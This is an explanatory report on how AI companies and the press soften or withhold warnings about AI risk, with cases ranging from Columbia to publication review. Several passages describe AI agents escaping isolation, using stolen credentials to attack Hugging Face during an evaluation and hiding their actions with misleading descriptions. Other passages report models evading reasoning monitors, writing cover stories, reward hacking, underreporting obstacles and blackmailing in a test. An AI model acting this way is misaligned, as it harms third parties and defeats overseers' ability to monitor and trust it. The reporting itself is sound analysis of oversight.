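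Test results also helped. GPT-6.1 and the flattering update of 2025 both had faults that would show up in ordinary use, but only GPT-6.1 had a fault that OpenAI could compare directly with the old model's using evaluations. A researcher who reports a worse score doesn't need to convince managers that her instincts are better than theirs, and is less likely to look like a troublemaker.

This advantage depends on the tests being accurate. GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better during tests will get good scores whether or not it is safe, and a researcher who distrusts those scores must again argue from judgement. For this reason thezvi, a persistent critic of the labs, thinks a new model with the same alignment scores as its predecessor is probably less safe.

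### Models that employees do not want to release

By November 2026, some employees were objecting to more than a single launch. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and those who knew the models feared that profit would take priority.

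The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at earning their training rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI gave some support for the second claim in its system card, where it reported that GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning, at least in some tests.

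The number of employees who hold these views is less certain. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 staff in March, judging by its plan to double to about 8,000. Two dozen people would be 0.6% of them even if they all worked there, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither company. The sources described their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that the debate is happening, but not that most staff are on one side.

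An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

Both companies have discussed keeping their best models for internal use. This would satisfy an employee who worried only about the public release, and the company would still benefit from the model. But Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An internal model also gets less outside scrutiny, so employees who succeed in stopping a release may find it harder to get their next warning heard.

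## How does softened language hide a risk?

The testers who said that a GPT-4o update felt "slightly off" were vague because they had not worked out what was wrong with it. People also choose mild words when they know exactly what is wrong. In *Politics and the English Language* (1946), Orwell argued that governments use such words for acts they could not defend in plain terms. Officials say "pacification" when aircraft bomb villages and drive people out, because the word names the event without making anyone picture it. Orwell also blamed habit, since a ready-made phrase saves the writer from having to think.

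The psychologist Albert Bandura focused on how a mild word affects the person who uses it. In his theory of moral disengagement, most people avoid doing harm because they would blame themselves afterwards, and "euphemistic labelling" is one of several ways to escape that blame. He cited a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues, in which people attacked a stranger more aggressively when the researchers presented the attack as a game. If Bandura is right, a manager who calls a skipped test a "streamlined evaluation" may be reassuring himself as much as his superiors.

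### Testing the effect on listeners

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, asked 1,906 US residents to judge actions described with either a harsh term, such as "torture", or a milder related one, such as "enhanced interrogation". People judged the action more favourably when they read the milder term. The difference shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers described the action in more detail.

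Walker and colleagues also found that people considered both versions largely truthful, and thought speakers who used either one were more trustworthy and moral than liars. An executive who softens a risk therefore gets some of the benefit of a lie with less danger to his reputation. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* found a similar effect among 3,081 people who read about bribery and fraud. Milder labels made the offences seem less serious, which made readers less likely to want punishment.

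These experiments are about misconduct, not technical risk, and their participants could not question the speaker, as a manager can. But the finding about detail probably carries over to companies. An engineer who has read the logs knows what "anomalous activity" refers to, but a board member may see only that phrase. The wording is therefore likely to have the most influence on the people with the most authority.

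### The Columbia slide

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their results on slides. Managers concluded that the crew was safe. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

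The engineers titled one slide *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*. Engineers call an estimate "conservative" when it errs on the side of caution. The computer model they used, Crater, had predicted deeper damage to the shuttle's protective tiles than foam caused in tests, so its predictions looked safe to rely on. But the test pieces were about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times larger. They put this fact at the very bottom of the slide.

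The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included a critique of the slide in its August 2003 report. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, noticed that the engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times. In one place it meant a barely relevant test result, in another the 640-fold difference in size (which the board later put at 400-fold), and in another enough damage to kill everyone on board. He suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more accurate heading. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the original slide without realising that lives were at stake.

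The board found the same problem in NASA's written hazard reports. Many relied on words such as "believed", or called a hazard an "Accepted Risk" because earlier flights had survived it. The board also observed that information gets shorter and simpler as it moves up a hierarchy, until weak signals drop out.

The slide did not cause the accident on its own. Managers had refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, and some told the board that they could not have done anything about the damage. The slide also dealt with tiles, but the fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing. A better heading might not have saved the crew, but managers who read Tufte's version would have known that the engineers could not tell how bad the damage was, which was a strong reason to take the pictures.

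The engineers put the crucial number on the slide, so they were not hiding anything either. They used a respectable technical word that described the tests accurately but also made the flight sound safer, and readers were already inclined to feel reassured.

### How OpenAI, METR and the press described one attack

OpenAI, the company responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, wrote about it, as did outside investigators and reporters, so their wording is easy to compare. OpenAI titled its first account, published on 21 July, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). Press headlines were more dramatic, such as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026).

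| Source | Wording | Who or what is the subject | What the phrase leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "partner to address security incident" | OpenAI and Hugging Face | One partner's models had attacked the other |
| OpenAI, 21 July | "driven by a combination of OpenAI models" | The incident | What the models did |
| OpenAI, 26 August | "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" | OpenAI's models | Who was responsible for the controls |
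| OpenAI, 26 August | "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" | Monitors | Who decided not to run them |
| METR, 26 August | "coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face" | OpenAI's agents | The people supervising the tests |
| Axios, 26 August | "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" | OpenAI | Which people at OpenAI |
| Axios, 29 August | "They sacrificed their own" | The agents | The "sacrifice" was the end of a test run |

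Whether a reader can tell who did what to whom is a more useful test of softened language than whether a sentence is passive. OpenAI's July heading is in the active voice, but a reader would not learn from it that an attack had taken place. "Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's models" is passive, yet it names both the attacker and the target. Writers on euphemism, including Bandura, often warn against the passive because it lets people omit whoever was responsible. That warning is useful but easy to apply too mechanically. Even Orwell used the passive, and *The New Republic*'s editors tease him for it in their introduction to a reprint of his essay.

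Below the heading, OpenAI was much plainer, calling the incident "unprecedented" and describing how its models had used stolen credentials to cheat on a test. But it also called the models "hyperfocused", a word that would suit an overly diligent employee, and wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was true, but OpenAI did not say when. Its alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Forlini reports that on 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

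By late August OpenAI was describing its models' actions as "misaligned" and writing that the incident "should never have occurred". Part of the change may reflect what it had learned since. OpenAI was less consistent about its own role. It admitted that "we did not extend" the usual safeguards to all internal tests, but wrote a few lines later that the monitors "did not run", as if nobody had made that choice. It did not mention the employees who had asked for better monitoring. The main headings in the plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, however, all name the company: "OpenAI is hardening", "OpenAI is increasing", "OpenAI is accelerating".

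OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot". The phrase understates what happened, because a warning shot is meant to miss and the attack hit another company's servers. OpenAI meant it as an alarm, though, and the rest of the post supports that reading.

METR used the bluntest verbs of the three, including "attack", "cheat" and "tamper", even though it edited its report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In an unusually open footnote, METR said that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of its drafting decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions. The report doesn't discuss OpenAI's own decisions because they were outside the agreed scope.

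METR also found that an AI system had softened its account of events. One agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a misleading description. A second AI agent, which METR was using to analyse the transcripts, failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the second agent did so intentionally. But companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so a summary may already be too mild by the time a person reads it.

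The press sometimes used wording no harsher than OpenAI's. In July, Fortune (2026) told readers that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published a month later, contradicts this. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board.

### Hallucination, misconfiguration, unsanctioned, low

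A term can be accurate for one fault and a euphemism for another. When a chatbot invents a court case, specialists say that it has "hallucinated". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to the term in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), because it suggests that the model tried to perceive the world and failed, when it was only producing plausible text. The word is also vague, since it covers both a wrong date and an invented drug dose. If a coding agent reports that its program passed a safety check, but its own reasoning shows that it skipped the check, calling the report a hallucination makes a deception sound like a mistake.

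"Misconfiguration" is precise when the writer names the setting, such as a firewall rule that left a test machine connected to the internet, because engineers then know what to fix. The word explains much less about why a model attacked somebody, since a wrong setting shows only how the model got out. It would also have fitted the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents exploited security holes that the software's makers did not know about. OpenAI described the holes that way.

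"Unsanctioned" means that nobody gave permission. The word suits METR's description of the agents' message board, because exchanging messages can be harmless and the problem was that OpenAI had not allowed it. It is far too weak for breaking into another company, because it leaves out the harm to that company.

"Low" risk is the hardest of these terms to judge, because its definition may be in another document. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Under its framework at the time, these ratings referred to written descriptions of what a model could do. A specialist could look them up, so the term was fairly precise, but someone who had not read the framework could easily mistake "low risk" for a claim that harm was unlikely.

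Vague words for probability mean very different things to different people unless they are defined. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

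A similar disagreement over "low" could be dangerous. Suppose one executive takes it to mean a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident per release, and another takes it to mean 1 in 20. Over 20 releases, the first expects about a 2% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.999²⁰) and the second about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both could sign the same document without noticing that they disagree. A rough range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", would expose the disagreement even if the evidence were too limited to support a single figure.

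### Governments drop the word "safety"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won’t change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

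The same press release ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* therefore called the announcement a significant departure from the original mandate. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, saw it as a turn towards the use of AI in defence.

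Engineers usually use "security" for protection against attackers and "safety" for protection against accidents. A model that breaks out of a test without anyone telling it to is both a security and a safety problem, and an agency that thinks only about human attackers could overlook it. The British government does not seem to have overlooked such risks. For the dangers that most concern frontier developers, the new name changed the institute's emphasis more than its work. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control.

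The American change went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new terms to the outside organisations working with its AI Safety Institute. The agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said the new centre would support innovation while still checking that AI systems were secure. The centre's remit still included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

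A newly elected government may change an agency's priorities, and neither renaming stopped anyone from giving a warning. The reported change to the American partners' terms is more worrying because it affects the words that outsiders use. A researcher who wants to keep working with the agency has a reason to describe a safety problem as a security or reliability problem. The description may be accurate, and her research may not change. But if the danger is that a model pursues goals nobody gave it, "security" and "reliability" both leave out the most important part.

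### When plain or alarming words mislead

Sometimes a technical term is the plainest one available. No everyday word is as exact as "zero-day vulnerability", which means a security hole that the software's maker does not yet know about. Other terms are exact only for specialists. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and it usually involves no break-in, so when Forlini wrote about the attack, she had to explain that this time the hacking was literal. A short explanation at first use solves most of this problem.

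Alarming words can distort a risk as much as mild ones. "Rogue" suggests that the agents had turned against the people who made them, but METR found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. Some agents also refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Axios' phrase "sacrificed their own" suggests deaths in battle, but those agents ended their test runs early so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Willison's phrase "accidental attack" is too mild. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but the agents planned it over several days.

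Plain wording can also make an audience trust a speaker less. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, showed American partisans different descriptions of the same political events. One side might say "expand voting rights" and the other "reduce election security", while the neutral version was "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Partisans rated speakers who used their own side's language as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used the neutral description. An engineer who writes "break-in" where everyone else writes "incident" may lose trust in a similar way, although the study did not look at companies. Some campaigners moderate their language to avoid losing trust.

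Walker's finding that detail weakens a euphemism suggests that the engineer can keep the customary label and put the facts directly after it: "Security incident: our models broke into another company's servers during a test that we were not monitoring." Managers will recognise the category and know what happened. However, Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read but cannot make it accurate. If the engineer does not yet know how many servers the models reached, the report should say so.

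## Who decides which risk research is published?

An engineer writing an internal report can usually choose her own words. If she wants to publish the same finding, her employer can change the words, delay the paper or refuse to release it. University scientists normally decide for themselves when to send a paper to a journal or conference, but scientists at AI companies need permission. Procedures differ, and a paper on a delicate topic may go through five stages:

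1. Before the study begins, the researcher clears the topic, and sometimes the method, with lawyers or policy staff.
2. A manager approves the draft.
3. Reviewers look for trade secrets, personal data and security holes that nobody has fixed yet.
4. Legal and communications staff ask for changes to the content or tone.
5. The company lets the authors submit the paper, tells them to wait, or refuses.

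The company reviews the paper before it goes to peer reviewers, the independent experts who advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. These experts do not know what the company took out.

If a company refuses to publish a draft, engineers who read it may still fix the problem it describes. But customers, regulators and other developers might also act on the finding if it were published, and they may have no other way to learn of it.

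### Google's "sensitive topics" review

The best-known dispute began in 2020 with the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote it with University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from training text too vast for anyone to inspect. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

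According to AIWI, Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. By her account, they told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names, and fired her after she questioned the order. Google said she had resigned. She had set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" focused on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He also told staff that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Both complaints are common, but reviewers usually respond to gaps in a paper by asking for the missing studies to be added. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures and never for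 how well they covered earlier research. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to a stricter standard than others.

The paper still came out in March 2021 because some of its authors did not work for Google, and the dispute brought it many more readers. Authors who all work for one company cannot publish over its objections as easily.

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters revealed that Google had added a further round of review that June, in an article republished by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process, but it found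 three papers that changed during company review.

| Subject | What the draft contained | What Google's researchers or their co-authors published |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | "Concerns" about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, with a mention of YouTube | The systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no Google products |
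| Translation | A statement that Google Translate was making mistakes | The authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, fixed inaccurate translations |
| Language models that repeat their training data | The finding, and a warning that such leaks could break copyright or European privacy law | The finding without the legal warning |

A senior manager had told the researchers who wrote the recommendation paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges, but the published sentence about fairness presented a concern as a benefit. The translation paper kept the facts, but readers had to combine two sentences to learn whose translations were wrong.

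The third edit is easier to defend. Computer scientists are not experts in copyright, and opponents could quote a Google employee's legal opinion against the company in court. The paper also kept its main finding, including the discovery that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter novel. But the risk of being quoted in court would have given a lawyer reason to remove the warning even if it were correct.

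Mitchell said that blocking papers on grounds unrelated to good peer review amounted to "censorship". Dean answered that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That is good evidence that Google had no general ban on criticism. It does not show how many of those papers Google softened, and Reuters could examine only the cases that insiders described.

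Dean promised to improve Google's review process, and AIWI says Gebru's case helped bring about the company's responsible AI unit. In February 2021 Reuters heard a recording of a staff meeting at which research executives announced a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said most papers would not need extra vetting. That month Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. The questionnaire may have made the review process more predictable, but Google still made the final decision on publication.

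### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and authors needed several approvals, according to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

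DeepMind told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that the new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that it does not block papers on security flaws, but gives the affected developer time to fix the flaws before publication.

Google has a reason to guard its methods. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models, and Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, presents the embargo as an attempt not to help rivals that way again. But concern for Google's reputation better explains a refusal to publish a paper showing that Gemini, its main model, does badly on a test. Such a paper tells rivals little about how to build Gemini, and anyone can run the same test on a model that is already on sale. Poor performance is not always a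 danger, though, so some of the withheld papers may have contained no warning.

Six months is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 after 11 weeks. A paper about a fault in Astra, held until six months after the model's release, would have appeared after most customers had stopped using the model.

A company that exposes a competitor's faults invites retaliation, but an agreement between the two can make it easier to do so. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published the results, including unflattering ones.

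### OpenAI's economists

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for far more capable AI, left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's work was reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He also wanted to be less biased and felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he had to say, but he could not say which reason was the main one.

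Later articles about Brundage often mention only the publishing limits. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but said "for me the constraints have become too much." He did not describe a particular danger that OpenAI had stopped him from revealing. Daniel Kokotajlo went further, telling Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications staff had growing influence.

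A year later the dispute was over research on jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and wrote to colleagues that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. Unnamed insiders said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses, while promoting its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. The chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

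OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. He may have meant that OpenAI should offer remedies along with bad news. If OpenAI applied that strictly, it would delay warnings about problems nobody yet knows how to solve. The unwritten rule that employees need a solution before they speak has a similar effect.

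Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release, so the accusation rests on Cunningham's message and on people readers cannot question. Their account is plausible, partly because a lobbying chief has little reason to want a paper on unemployment. But the reporting line alone does not prove that he blocked one.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced a programme that lets outside economists use its tools and data (OpenAI, 2026). Their reputations and university posts make them harder to silence than employees. But OpenAI selects projects partly for their "fit with Exchange priorities" and subjects them to "review processes". The programme's value depends heavily on whether OpenAI can stop a paper from being published, which OpenAI does not state in its announcement.

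### Meta's control over questions

Google's reviewers mostly changed papers that were already written. Former Meta researchers said that the company's lawyers could also decide which questions a study would cover. Most of their allegations concern virtual reality and other products outside AI, but lawyers could control research on a chatbot in the same way.

In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta tightened its rules after Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021, requiring researchers on sensitive subjects to show a lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. He said Meta softened or erased findings, destroyed recordings and notes, and kept some results from other teams. When his surveys found that virtual reality was harming users, he said, Meta told him to describe the harm as industry-wide. He said it also removed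 questions about psychological harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know.

*Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" built on selected examples. Six current and former researchers supported the allegations with internal documents that advised staff to avoid words such as "illegal". Some of the practices can be innocent. For example, privacy law can require a company to delete data it collected from children without a parent's consent. But that would not explain removing a question about distress. Removing it meant that a later search of the company's files would find no answers to the question.

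An AI product can be unsafe even if lawyers have approved it. In August 2025 reporters revealed a 200-page Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. AIWI notes that Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. Meta said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

According to The Information, Meta also added a review for papers from FAIR, its long-established AI research laboratory, and the change upset some staff. A spokesperson replied that Meta had "not prevented researchers from publishing", heise online's *FAIR* reports. The complaint was about sharing useful methods with competitors, and nobody in these accounts says the review blocked a warning.

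### When the secret is the danger

A company can usually withhold dangerous details without hiding the danger. In 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 publicly but at first withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce disinformation. Outsiders knew what OpenAI was withholding and why, so they could debate whether it was right to do so. When OpenAI later described that caution as outdated, Brundage, its former policy lead, accused it of "rewriting" its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

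Warnings are harder to separate from trade secrets when the secret is a model's design. For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors would have less text to check if a new design did more of its reasoning in internal numerical states and less in words. A researcher could hardly explain that danger without describing the design.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three said they had warned internally about designs that could make models harder to understand or control, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". Anthropic also restricts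 what its staff may share about model designs. It excludes them from most of what staff may tell METR, even though it gives METR's researchers "employee-like access".

Companies can still let outsiders draw their own conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in its first Frontier Risk Report, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore keep a fact out of the report, but could not make METR describe the rest more favorably.

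### What companies publish against themselves

Frontier developers do publish a lot of information that embarrasses them. In 2025 Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Opus 4 usually tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test where it faced replacement and had the chance to do so. Later that year it disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 tends to leave obstacles out of its reports. Frenkel and colleagues note that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all revealed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems.

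These disclosures are evidence against a policy of hiding every risk. They also differ from the papers that companies reportedly softened or withheld. A report that a model can plot blackmail or break into a server is alarming, but it can also attract customers because the ability is impressive. A report that Google Translate makes mistakes, or that AI will put people out of work, has no such benefit. The cases are too few to prove that companies choose on this basis. OpenAI's account of an update that made its model flatter users is an exception, though users had already noticed that fault.

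System cards also mostly cover models that a company is releasing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* recounts how the public learned from unnamed sources about employees' fears over unreleased models.

### How an outsider could tell

No single sign separates legitimate review from suppression, but several together would make a strong case.

| What to look at | Suggests ordinary review | Suggests suppression |
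|---|---|---|
| What reviewers remove | Details that someone could copy or misuse | The finding, or the name of the company's product |
| Reasons they give | A specific secret, error or security hole | Tone, timing or reputation |
| Direction of the changes | They tone down flattering claims too | They soften only bad news |
| Length of a delay | Until a fix or a stated date | Indefinite |
| Who has the last word | People who can judge the research | Communications or lobbying staff |

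Outsiders can sometimes learn who makes the final decision on publication, but they rarely see the rest of the process unless somebody leaks a draft, and the cases that leak tend to be the worst ones.

Medicine has a better method, which is to count the studies that began and check which were published. Erick Turner and colleagues did this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) for 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as negative, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% of all 74 by the regulator's judgment.

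Nobody can check which of AI companies' studies on jobs or users' mental health go unpublished, because there is no comparable public list of the studies the companies begin. Such a list would not need to include results. If OpenAI had listed ten employment studies and published four, outsiders could at least ask about the other six.

After the Meta hearing, a group of US senators asked the company for its policies on reviewing research proposals (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025). Written policies can look harmless. Meta, for example, advised researchers to "be mindful" of how they framed their studies. The senators would learn much more by comparing a sample of drafts with the final versions and the reviewers' comments.

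## How do outside audiences shape public warnings?

People who warn the public about AI often adjust their message to suit the reaction they expect, even when no company reviewer is involved. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

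The guests had misjudged the official. They might never have found out, because someone who hears only mild warnings has little reason to admit being more worried. A researcher might think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone.

| Audience | What she expects | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| A senator | He will dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction | "AI could help terrorists make a weapon" |
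| Investors | They will sell if they think a release will slip | "New rules could affect our plans" |
| A journalist | He will put her most dramatic phrase in the headline | "There are open questions about control" |
| Colleagues | They will think less of her if she sounds certain | "Estimates vary a lot" |

All four statements may be true, but none of her listeners learns what she thinks.

### The spiral of silence

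The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that such choices can add up until a whole society misjudges its own opinions. In her theory, which she called the spiral of silence, people fear being shunned, so they keep track of which views seem to be gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered go quiet, which makes their side look smaller and silences more of them. According to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*, a "hard core" keeps talking regardless, and researchers still dispute whether fear of isolation is the real cause.

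Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 are worried about AI and 40 are not. If 30% of the worried people and 60% of the others speak up, a listener hears from 18 people who are worried and 24 who are not, so the majority sounds like a minority. Suppose the worried people then become discouraged and only 20% of them keep speaking, while the others grow more confident and 70% of them speak. The listener now hears from 12 worried people and 28 others, even though nobody has changed their mind.

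Real effects are usually smaller than this. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), by Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski, pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and whether they expressed it. If half of all people speak up, this means that roughly 55% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered. The effect was no weaker online. It was much larger when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues they had experienced in their own lives. The correlation was then 0.34, or about 67% compared with 33% by the same conversion.

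Few of these studies followed people long enough to see a spiral of silence develop. Matthes did so in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, using three rounds of survey data on unemployment, and his results supported the theory.

Most voters have no direct experience of AI escaping human control, so the smaller figure probably fits them better. Employees of AI companies work on the problem every day, and many of their friends are colleagues. If the pattern in politics also holds here, they should find it harder to speak frankly to each other than to strangers.

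### Politicians and the race with China

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, amid a wave of public warnings from AI employees. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that two days later President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*, relaying a CNBC report, says he also told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Trump didn't say which leakers he meant, but AI employees might reasonably have hesitated to talk to reporters.

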